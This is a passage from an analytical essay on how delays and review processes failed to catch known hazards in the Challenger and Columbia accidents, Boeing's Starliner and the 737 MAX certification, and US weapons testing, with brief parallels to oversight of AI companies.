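NASA had planned to launch *Challenger* on 22 January. It postponed the flight three times, then called off an attempt on the 27th because of crosswinds. No one used these delays to study how the seals behaved in the cold, although Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, had been seeking more data since October on how quickly the rubber sprang back. The delays increased the danger. On 25 January forecasters expected temperatures in the mid-sixties Fahrenheit (about 18°C). By the afternoon of the 27th they were predicting the low twenties (about −5°C) overnight.

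The last postponement did at least lead a Marshall manager to ask a Thiokol colleague soon afterward whether the company had any concerns about the cold forecast. Ebeling gathered the engineers in Utah that afternoon, and by 8:45 p.m. Florida time they were presenting charts by telephone to NASA managers at Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center.

They argued that cold rubber is too stiff to follow the metal as the joint opens. In a 1985 bench test, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal plates as they separated. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended ten minutes later. In flight, a joint had only a fraction of a second to seal. The joint temperature on the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, was 53°F (12°C), and Boisjoly had found "jet black" soot behind the first ring. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering,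 recommended not launching below 53°F. Investigators later estimated the temperature of *Challenger*'s joints at 31°F.

Some evidence supported the NASA managers. A flight at 75°F had also left soot behind a ring. Test motors had fired at temperatures down to 40°F without damage to their joints, and two rings in a laboratory device had sealed at 30°F. But workers had smoothed the putty in the test motors beforehand, and the laboratory device was not a real joint.

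Nobody that night compared the launch temperatures of flights with and without field-joint damage, which would have helped most. The participants looked only at the flights with damage, whose temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F show no obvious pattern. The flights without damage had all launched at 66°F or above. The Rogers Commission later included them and found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, and on all four flights at 63°F or colder.

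All four cold flights also came after NASA had raised the pressure of the leak test, which itself caused damage. One can allow for this by looking only at the 15 flights from February 1984 onwards, when the higher pressure was standard for field joints. Six of the 15 had damaged field joints, including all four cold ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 91 (of the 1,365 ways to pick four flights from 15, only 15 pick four damaged ones). This calculation, which takes a few minutes by hand, would have supported what Boisjoly was saying, though it would not have proved that the seals would fail at 31°F.

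Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when NASA asked him to. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that no rule set a minimum temperature for the joints. He said Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, and that it might ground the Shuttle until April.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson made their case again, with a sketch and photographs, and gave up when they saw nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided among themselves that Thiokol would recommend launching.

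Lund later tried to explain to the Rogers Commission why he had changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and the engineers could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail. Kelsey had been in the opposite position at the FDA, where Merrell had the burden of proof.

The warning stopped at Level III because Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to pass it on. At about 11:30 p.m. the two men telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the Level II manager, to tell him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering parts of the boosters. They did not mention the seals. Mulloy later maintained that the seals were a Level III matter, since the launch violated no criterion. In the morning, inspectors measured about 8°F on the surface of the right booster near its lower end but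 did not report it, because there was no limit for surface temperature.

The Rogers Commission found that no safety specialist took part in the teleconference because nobody had thought to invite one. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation.

### How large people thought the risk was

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, wrote an appendix to its report called *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). He found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Engineers gave the higher figures, and managers gave the very low ones. He pointed out that a risk of 1 in 100,000 would mean NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The Shuttle eventually flew 135 times and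 was lost twice, or about once in 68 flights.

Before *Challenger*'s last flight, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a vehicle. That record was weak evidence for settling the disagreement. If the risk was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 successes in a row was about 79%, and if it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was almost 100%. Someone who initially found the two figures equally plausible should have moved only slightly towards the managers' view. But each time a booster came back damaged, people at NASA and Thiokol became more willing to fly with the same damage again, which Feynman called "a kind of Russian roulette".

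He also objected to how managers described safety margins. They had said that erosion of a third of the ring's radius left a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it should have carried undamaged. The bridge has no safety factor, even though it has not collapsed, because the crack shows that the designers misunderstood something.

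### Drift or a calculated risk

Diane Vaughan spent most of a decade in the archives for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She first suspected misconduct and planned to test this by looking for broken rules, as she explains in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She concluded that NASA's people had largely followed the rules. Even waiving a safety requirement, for example, was an established procedure with its own forms and signatures.

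Vaughan's explanation was the normalization of deviance. Engineers found unexpected damage, analysed it, and gave a technical reason for tolerating it. The next flight came back safely, which seemed to confirm the reason, and everyone came to expect the damage. When somewhat worse damage appeared, they compared it with the new baseline instead of the original design. No single step looked reckless to the people taking it. The pressure to keep launching made each step easier, and few people saw all the steps because the work was divided between offices.

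*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI companies and contrasts it with an "amoral calculator" model, in which managers knowingly weigh the advantages and disadvantages of breaking a safety norm and choose to break it. The Rogers Commission's view was closer to the amoral calculator model, though not identical to it. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission concluded that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous. The commission also found that Thiokol's management had reversed its recommendation "in order to accommodate a major customer".

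For 1981 to 1985, Vaughan's account seems better. Managers who were consciously gambling would be unlikely to record on an official list that a leak could mean the loss of the vehicle and crew. Even Boisjoly was comfortable with continued flights under normal conditions, because tests suggested that the second ring would seal in the first moments after ignition. Hardy's refusal to launch without Thiokol's agreement would also be odd if he had decided to run a known risk.

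It explains the last night less well. The forecast was far outside what people had learned to accept, and the engineers said so, unanimously as far as Boisjoly knew. Four managers overruled them after NASA, an important customer, expressed displeasure. The company had reason to worry about keeping the contract. Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give it to a competitor because of the seals. Mason testified that NASA's remarks made little difference to him, but Lund said they had changed what he thought he had to prove.

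The two accounts have different implications for delay. If managers knowingly take a risk because of the schedule, removing the deadline could make them more careful. If people are gradually getting used to a system's faults, extra time may not help, and may even do harm if they keep operating the system. The Shuttle flew 22 more times in the more than four years between the first eroded O-ring and the Challenger accident.

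### Sixteen days in orbit

*Columbia* lifted off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam weighing less than two pounds broke off the external fuel tank and struck the front edge of the left wing at hundreds of miles an hour. The crew did scientific work in orbit for 16 days. On 1 February, during re-entry, hot gas entered the wing through the damaged edge and the Shuttle broke apart.

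The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that foam from the external tank had a history much like that of the O-rings. NASA's design requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could hit the Shuttle, yet foam had come off on most of the flights for which pictures existed. On at least six earlier flights, it had come from the same part of the tank as on *Columbia*'s final flight. On one of these, in October 2002, the foam dented a booster. Managers ordered a study of the cause but kept flying, and the study was unfinished when *Columbia* launched in January 2003.

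Analysts noticed the strike on film the day after launch. None of the cameras had a clear view of the spot where the foam had hit, so engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The board identified three separate requests:

- Bob Page, who led the film analysts, asked Wayne Hale, a Shuttle manager at Kennedy, to look into getting pictures.
- A manager at the contractor United Space Alliance asked on behalf of the team assessing the debris strike.
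- Rodney Rocha, a leader of that team, asked through the engineering department at Johnson whether NASA could "beg" for help from outside agencies.

On 22 January Hale and another manager contacted the Defense Department, which began working out what it could do. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, heard about this and tried to find out who had a formal requirement for pictures. Her inquiries did not reach Rocha's team, and she found no requirement. NASA cancelled the request that day. A NASA official then told the Defense Department that the inquiry had not come through the proper channel.

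Rocha's request had a similar problem. He had sent it through the engineering department instead of mission operations, so managers took it for something engineers would like to have, unrelated to flight safety. He drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it.

His team now had to show that the damage was serious to get the pictures that would have shown whether it was. The board compared this with the teleconference before *Challenger*, when engineers also had to prove that the situation was unsafe. The *Columbia* team relied partly on a computer model called Crater, which Boeing had calibrated with pieces of debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam that hit the shuttle. On 24 January the team reported that it saw no danger to the flight, but that its analysis was very uncertain. The managers discussed the conclusion but largely left out the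 uncertainty. In tests after the accident, the board fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel, and it made a hole about 16 inches across.

Ham had also remarked at a meeting on 21 January that there was not much anyone could do about foam damage during the flight. Her remark shows a weakness in the toy model, which treats *f*, the share of time spent on evaluation, and *a*, the chance that a finding changes the decision, as independent. If managers believe that no finding could change anything, they have little reason to evaluate, so a low *a* also lowers *f*. The Mission Management Team was supposed to meet every day, but it met only five times in 16 days, and not at all over the long holiday weekend after the launch.

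The board asked NASA to work out whether anyone could have saved the crew. Workers at Kennedy were already preparing another Shuttle, *Atlantis*, for a launch on 1 March. If NASA had understood the damage within about a week and prepared *Atlantis* around the clock, it might have been able to launch the Shuttle as early as 10 February without skipping any essential tests. *Columbia*'s crew could have stretched their supplies until about 15 February, when the chemical that removes carbon dioxide from the air would have run out. That would have left about five days for *Atlantis* to reach them and for the astronauts to cross over in spacesuits.

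The board judged this rescue challenging but feasible. It depended on almost faultless preparation, and another crew would have launched with the same kind of foam on the tank. A repair in orbit with materials on board looked much riskier. Either plan had to start early, so the time NASA spent deciding whether it needed pictures reduced the time available for a rescue.

### What the long pauses fixed

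NASA did not fly another Shuttle until 29 September 1988, 975 days after the *Challenger* accident. Engineers redesigned the field joint with an extra metal lip that limited how far its parts could bend apart. They added a third O-ring and heaters, and replaced the putty with insulation that closed the gap more reliably. They tested the design by firing full-size motors, including one with deliberate flaws in its joints. The Shuttle made 110 more flights, and no booster joint caused another accident.

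During these 975 days, unlike the six days by which *Challenger*'s launch had slipped, the engineers' work determined the launch date, because NASA knew which part had failed and would not fly until it had a new one. The engineers already had possible solutions before the accident, but nothing had made everyone else wait for them. In August 1985 Thiokol gave NASA a list of 43 possible designs for sealing the field joint, and Marshall ordered new casings that summer to test some changes.

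The pause improved NASA's decision-making much less. The agency set up a safety office at headquarters, as the Rogers Commission had recommended. The *Columbia* board found that this office had no direct authority over Shuttle operations, and that safety staff at the field centres relied on the programmes they were checking for much of their funding. Schedule pressure had also returned. NASA had promised to launch a major part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screen saver counting down to the date. The board wrote that "the causes of the institutional failure responsible for Challenger have not been fixed".

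NASA took another long pause after *Columbia* but did not fully solve the technical problem. When *Discovery* launched in July 2005, after two and a half years of work on the tank, a large piece of foam came off a different part of it. The foam missed the Shuttle, and NASA stopped flying for another year. By then, however, crews routinely inspected the wings in orbit with a camera on a long boom and could shelter on the space station if they found damage, so they could survive even if NASA had been wrong about the foam before launch.

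### Starliner, and delay as a source of pressure

On 19 February 2026, NASA published an independent investigation of the first crewed flight of Starliner, a capsule Boeing built to carry astronauts to the space station. Five of the capsule's thrusters failed as it approached the station in June 2024, and for a time the crew could not fully control it. They recovered four of the five and docked. When NASA released the findings, it classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which also covers the loss of *Challenger* and *Columbia*.

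Starliner was years late by then, and its thrusters had given trouble on both earlier, uncrewed flights. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote in a letter quoted by NASASpaceflight (2026) that the investigations of those flights had often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a fault as an "unexplained anomaly". Before the first flight, in 2019, tests had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than they were qualified for. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, NASA accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight without resolving this.

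The investigators' findings about the schedule are the most direct evidence here that a late project can still lack time to be careful. Over the five years before the crewed flight, Starliner was within six months of a planned launch date for 41 months, because the date kept slipping a little at a time. SpaceQ (2026) quotes the investigators' conclusion that this "persistent proximity to launch" created high stress, restricted the work on reducing risks and wore people out. The investigators also linked more than thirty scheduled launch attempts to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue".

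Boeing could have planned a long series of thruster tests if a two-year delay had been announced at the start, but not if the same delay had come two months at a time, because no one could have counted on having more than two months. The toy model does not account for this, since it adds up all the days of delay as though evaluators knew about them in advance.

NASA also wanted Starliner to succeed so that it would not depend on SpaceX alone to carry astronauts, and it has acknowledged that this goal influenced engineering decisions. Its hands-off approach to the contract had left it without enough knowledge of the spacecraft. Some interviewees felt that NASA had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. One person compared arguing against the prevailing view to "pushing a rock uphill".

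Still, NASA chose caution when deciding how to return the crew, unlike in 1986 and 2003. The astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, were safe on the station while NASA and Boeing spent the summer analysing flight data and testing thrusters on the ground. The meetings were bad-tempered, and technical teams complained that they had too little time between meetings to study the data. NASA brought Starliner back empty in September 2024, and the astronauts came home the following March in a SpaceX capsule. During Starliner's descent another thruster failed, leaving only one for that direction of control. The investigators found that anyone on board would have died if that one had failed too.

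## The Boeing 737 MAX: five years of certification with delegated checks

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner spent more than five years in certification, then crashed twice within five months, killing 346 people. According to the Department of Transportation, Boeing applied for approval in January 2012, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, granted it in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX fell into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A diver also died during the recovery work. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157.

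On both flights a faulty sensor set off software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing's staff had noticed most of the problems with MCAS, but the regulator heard little about them until people had died. At NASA, warnings about the O-rings had at least reached formal reviews.

### How Boeing checked its own aircraft

The first 737 won approval in 1967. Boeing applied to amend that certificate, so it did not have to show that every part of the 737 MAX met the latest rules. It also obtained exceptions. Most newer airliners have a system that displays faults in one place and helps pilots decide which to deal with first, but the FAA accepted Boeing's argument that fitting one to the MAX would be impractical and expensive. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought such a system might have reduced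 the confusion in the cockpits of the two MAX aircraft that crashed. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), is the most detailed account of the certification and draws on company emails and interviews with managers.

Under delegated certification, the FAA lets a manufacturer's employees check compliance on its behalf. Since 2005 it has done this through a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization, in which the company runs a unit of its own staff. At Boeing these employees were called authorized representatives, and they were supposed to act for the FAA, not Boeing, when they judged whether a design met the rules. The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical for its own engineers.

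Certification of the 737 MAX was divided into plans, each covering how Boeing would show that some part of the aircraft complied. The transport department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), an internal watchdog, later compiled a timeline of the process without making recommendations (DOT OIG, 2020). The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS* gives the timeline's figures on delegation. The FAA had delegated 28 of 87 plans to Boeing in late 2013, 79 of 91 by November 2016, and all 91 by the time it approved the aircraft.

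Some of this increase would have been reasonable if the FAA's engineers had settled the difficult questions before handing over the rest, but with MCAS they had not. When Boeing surveyed the representatives in 2016, 39% of those who answered perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

### How MCAS became dangerous

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them differently, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

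At first Boeing intended MCAS only for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, and it could move the stabiliser by up to about 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 the company extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect, and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle of the airflow, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, the software could keep pushing the nose down until the pilots switched off the power to the stabiliser.

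Aviation rules require more protection against failures with worse effects. A "catastrophic" failure must be extremely improbable, usually taken to mean less than once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. A "major" failure, which reduces safety margins or increases the crew's workload, may happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, a rating that made it acceptable for the system to rely on one sensor.

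The rating depended on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing assumed they would respond within about four seconds, in line with FAA guidance. But in November 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, although at least four authorized representatives knew. Boeing replied that no rule required it to share the document.

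The two crashes and the flight before the first one give some idea of how good the assumption was. Of the three crews that the committee describes, only the one with a third person to help survived. On 28 October 2018, the aircraft that would crash the next day had the same fault. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew which switches to use, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain did not write down that they had used the switches, so the next crew did not know.

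### What the regulator and pilots did not know

Boeing had a strong financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA made pilots of the previous 737 train in a simulator before flying the new one. Across Southwest's orders and options, that could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim, because calling it a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed with the plan.

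That description was technically accurate, and Boeing did give the FAA some information about MCAS, occasionally even calling it new. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), Boeing also argued to regulators that a similar system had worked well on a military tanker, the KC-46. But the version on the 737 MAX differed in important ways that pilots did not learn about.

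On the morning of 30 March 2016, two senior managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS. A few hours later Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed thought MCAS still worked as first designed. The House committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the change when he asked, so the timing may have been a coincidence. Boeing was now relying on pilots who had never heard of MCAS to react quickly if it failed.

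Several people at Boeing asked the right questions. In December 2015 an authorized representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot, someone asked what would happen if the sensor data were wrong. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which was false. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. The answer was that it probably wasn't, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could gradually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, which is roughly how both crews later died.

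Michael Teal, the programme's chief engineer, was one of the managers who approved the more powerful version of MCAS. He told the committee he had not known that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react. He had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him.

### Why the completed steps missed the danger

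*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. Boeing submitted safety analyses, FAA pilots flew the aircraft, and a separate group of FAA specialists decided how much training pilots needed. But the audit also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident.

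The certification process relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes. Boeing did not identify MCAS as one, so the FAA did not focus on it, as The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* explains. Boeing wanted to avoid scrutiny of MCAS and was helping to decide what the FAA examined.

In April 2015 the FAA chose to keep approval of the most relevant document, the stabiliser's safety analysis, in its own hands. It delegated that approval only in December 2016, a month after Boeing submitted a new version. The engineer who reviewed the analysis told the inspector general that when he recommended delegation, he did not know MCAS had been made more powerful. The FAA's test pilots knew about the change because they had flown the aircraft, but the information did not reach the engineers assessing the system.

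A second analysis covered the flight-control computer, which ran MCAS. In January 2017 the FAA stamped the analysis "rejected" because some details needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later.

Boeing did not repeat its analysis of single and multiple failures after making MCAS more powerful. Two other internal analyses from 2016 identified conditions in which the failure could be catastrophic, but the company treated them as documents it did not have to submit. When Boeing briefed the FAA on some of these gaps after the Lion Air crash, the FAA did not find that any of them broke its rules.

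Boeing also left one actual violation uncorrected. The approved design included an alert for when the two sensors disagreed, but a software error left it inoperative on more than 80% of the aircraft. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and decided to wait until 2020 to fix it. An authorized representative accepted that plan. Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers until after the Lion Air crash, by which time it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the faulty alert.

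### The risk estimate and the second crash

Within days of the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA issued notices reminding pilots how to deal with a stabiliser moving on its own, but neither notice mentioned MCAS. The FAA had named the system in a draft of its order but removed the name. Boeing explained MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it.

In December 2018 the FAA projected that if MCAS was not fixed, the 737 MAX would have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing over 2,900 people. It decided to let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software, and said more than once that it did not have the data to justify a grounding.

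The estimate covered several decades, so it did not show how high the risk would be over the next few months. Suppose the 15 crashes were spread evenly over 30 years, or one every two years. The chance of at least one in the 132 days between the two accidents would then be about 17%. The fleet was still small in 2018, which would lower the figure. However, the 737 MAX had already crashed once in its first 17 months of service, when even fewer were flying. At that rate, the chance would be about 22%, although a single accident is little to go on. Either figure is very high for one fault in one type of modern airliner.

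The FAA had produced a clear warning that included a numerical estimate, but it is doubtful that the warning was widely shared. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told House investigators a year later that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate. According to HSToday, the inspector general has since warned that the FAA may not consistently follow the most effective methods for assessing risk after a safety event.

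In January 2019 the FAA began its own detailed analysis of MCAS. Several of its engineers said this was the first time anyone had shown them how the whole system worked. They were doing the right work, but airlines were carrying passengers in the meantime, whereas the toy model assumes that nobody uses the system during the delay. Boeing was still working on the software when the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did on 13 March 2019.

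### The second delay

The grounding lasted 616 days, about a third as long as the original certification, and the FAA ended it on 18 November 2020. Many people had expected it to be short because the problem seemed to need only a software update. This time the reviewers knew which system had failed, and no airline could fly passengers on the plane until they had finished.

The FAA delegated none of the decisions on whether Boeing's changes complied with the rules. It also set up a Technical Advisory Board to review the design, procedures and training a second time. Union College lists the board among the bodies that took part. An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, examined the original certification and concluded that Boeing should have presented MCAS as a novel system. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022) also records the inspector general's audit and an inquiry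 by a special committee that the transport secretary appointed.

The reviewers also found problems unrelated to the sensor. In June 2019 FAA pilots simulated the failure of a microprocessor in the flight-control computer and found that it, too, could push the nose down in a way that was hard to correct quickly. Boeing then changed the software so that the two flight-control computers checked each other, which Insurance Journal (2020) describes as an extensive change. Engineers also discovered that some wires to the tail ran so close together that a short circuit might move the stabiliser, and Boeing had to separate them. In February 2020 inspectors found debris in the fuel tanks of dozens of aircraft waiting for delivery.

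Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagree. The new version activates only once each time the angle gets too steep, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling on the control column. Boeing also repaired the alert, and the FAA required simulator training, which the company had spent years trying to avoid.

Even this review may not have been fully independent. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, relying partly on whistleblowers, alleged that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. If so, Boeing interfered with the measurement that had mattered most in the original certification. The hardware and software changes would still have made the aircraft much safer, since they made an MCAS failure far less likely.

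### Too little review or the wrong review

The two main explanations of the failed certification suggest different remedies. The House committee's explanation was that excessive delegation had weakened the FAA's oversight. In a survey of FAA staff, 54% of those in the certification service said the agency did not delegate appropriately. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favour, including in a dispute over the 737 MAX's rudder cables. Barkett and colleagues agree, arguing that decades of successful collaboration had led the FAA to trust Boeing instead of verifying its work. They see a parallel in AI companies that assess their own models.

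The other explanation is that the aircraft had plenty of review, but much of it concerned the wrong things. The committee's senior Republicans were closer to this view. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*, they stressed that the FAA had followed its process and relied on assumptions that it and Boeing would have to re-examine.

The delegation figures support the committee's Democrats less than they seem to. The FAA kept the key safety analyses until the last few months, and its engineer still did not know how powerful MCAS had become. If the agency had kept all 91 plans, he would have read the same incomplete account, so more hours of that kind of review would have added little.

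The FAA's engineers came to understand MCAS once they started their own investigation in 2019. They could have done so in 2016 if someone had told them to look at it or if they had chosen for themselves what to examine. The FAA probably needed more independence in deciding what to investigate and enough people to do the investigating, and simply taking back the delegated paperwork would not have provided either.

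Defenders of delegation make the good practical argument that aircraft are complicated, the FAA has a limited staff, and the people who know most about a design usually work for the company that made it. Regulators around the world delegate some of their work, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. To do all of this itself, the FAA would need many more engineers, and it would have to hire them from the same companies.

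They can also point to the safety record, which shows that delegation was compatible with very safe flying. In 2018 the FAA calculated that deaths per passenger on American commercial flights had fallen by 95% in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death in an accident.

It is less clear that delegation caused the improvement. Pilot training, air traffic control, maintenance and accident investigation also contributed, and the FAA had approved many of the aircraft in service before it introduced its current delegation scheme. The House committee examined two Boeing models certified under that scheme, the 787 and the 737 MAX, and both were later grounded. The 787's batteries caught fire in 2013, though nobody died. Two models are a small sample, and the committee did not study how the scheme worked at other manufacturers.

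The history of MCAS partly supports the defenders of delegation. Boeing's employees had the expertise to spot the danger and did so several times, years before the FAA. But they had no duty to pass on much of what they knew, and the company had reasons to prefer that they didn't. Ending delegation could have left the FAA with less expertise and no better access to what Boeing's engineers told each other.

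### The new law, the door plug and what Boeing got back

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, kept delegation but changed its terms. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates certain safety findings, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. The FAA must also approve the employees who act on its behalf at makers of large airliners, and managers who improperly pressure them can face fines.

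These provisions closely match what went wrong with MCAS. The law also barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system. The 737 MAX 7 and MAX 10 were not ready in time, so Congress exempted them in exchange for other safety improvements. The inspector general had also made 14 recommendations. His office lists two as still open, including one for the FAA to update its rules for adding new technology to old designs.

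On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. All 177 people on board survived. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use as an emergency exit. The NTSB found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so others could repair rivets, and had closed it without putting the bolts back.

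This was a manufacturing fault, so a better design review would not have caught it. Boeing's procedures required workers to record whenever they removed such a part, and that record would have led to an inspection once they had put it back. Nobody made the record, so nobody inspected the bolts. The MCAS paperwork was largely complete and contributed little to safety, but here a routine form would probably have prevented the accident. In June 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and supervision, and criticised the FAA for failing to deal effectively with repeated problems in Boeing's record-keeping.

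After the accident, the FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft and capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month. It also continued to issue the airworthiness certificate that every new airliner needs, a job it had taken over from Boeing for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022.

During 2025 the FAA began to relax these controls. It renewed Boeing's delegation authority for three years from June. From late September it again let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the FAA taking alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to spend more time watching how Boeing builds its aircraft. That seems sensible after the door plug blowout, provided the inspectors do spend the time on the factory floor. In October the FAA raised the 737 MAX production limit to 42 a month. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 were still uncertified at the end of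 the year.

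## Weapons testing in the US military

Boeing had a large say in what the FAA examined on the 737 MAX. For major weapons, the US Congress has tried to avoid that problem by having an office that neither builds nor buys the weapons oversee the final tests. But the office cannot keep a failed weapon out of service, and in 2025 the Pentagon cut the office's civilian staff by more than 60%.

### Who tests and who decides

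Engineers from the manufacturer and the military first do developmental testing. They check whether the parts, and then the whole weapon, meet their technical specifications, and fix what doesn't work. In operational testing, which comes later, military crews use the weapon under realistic conditions. Testers judge whether it is "effective", meaning troops can carry out their mission with it, and "suitable", which depends on how often it breaks down and how hard it is to maintain. Operational testing can reveal problems that the specifications didn't cover, such as a radio that meets its specified range but has buttons soldiers can't work in gloves.

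Meanwhile, the manufacturer builds the weapon in small numbers. Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, bars a major weapon from going beyond this "low-rate" production until its initial operational testing is complete.

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. According to an August 2026 letter to the Secretary of Defense published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the Senate voted 91 to 5 for it after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam. Earlier Pentagon test officials had worked under the people in charge of developing and buying weapons. The new director reported directly to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress.

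The director must approve the plan for operational testing before it starts, and afterwards reports on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable. A senior acquisition official then decides whether to begin full production, and may do so even if the report is highly critical. The director can therefore delay a weapon if the planned test is inadequate, but not if the weapon performs badly. Kelsey had more power at the FDA, where an inadequate application could not go forward without her agreement.

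### The Patriot in Iraq

The Patriot, a ground-based system that tracks targets by radar and fires missiles to destroy them, had been in service since the 1980s. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that in March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq by the US and its allies, Patriot crews shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three airmen, and a US pilot bombed a Patriot radar that was tracking his aircraft. The Patriots were there to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, though they could also protect themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The system had mistaken one of the two aircraft it shot down for an anti-radiation missile and the other for a ballistic missile.

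The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, investigated the Patriot missile system. Its full report is classified, and the public summary does not list the formal tests the Patriot had been through. The summary does describe three failures, one of which people had known about for years.

An electronic identification system called Mode IV also failed. A Patriot battery sends an aircraft a coded radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft should send back the right reply. The board found that Mode IV had performed very poorly in Iraq, and that this was "not exactly a surprise", because it had also done so in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had ever mustered enough resolve to fix a danger that evaluations had repeatedly found.

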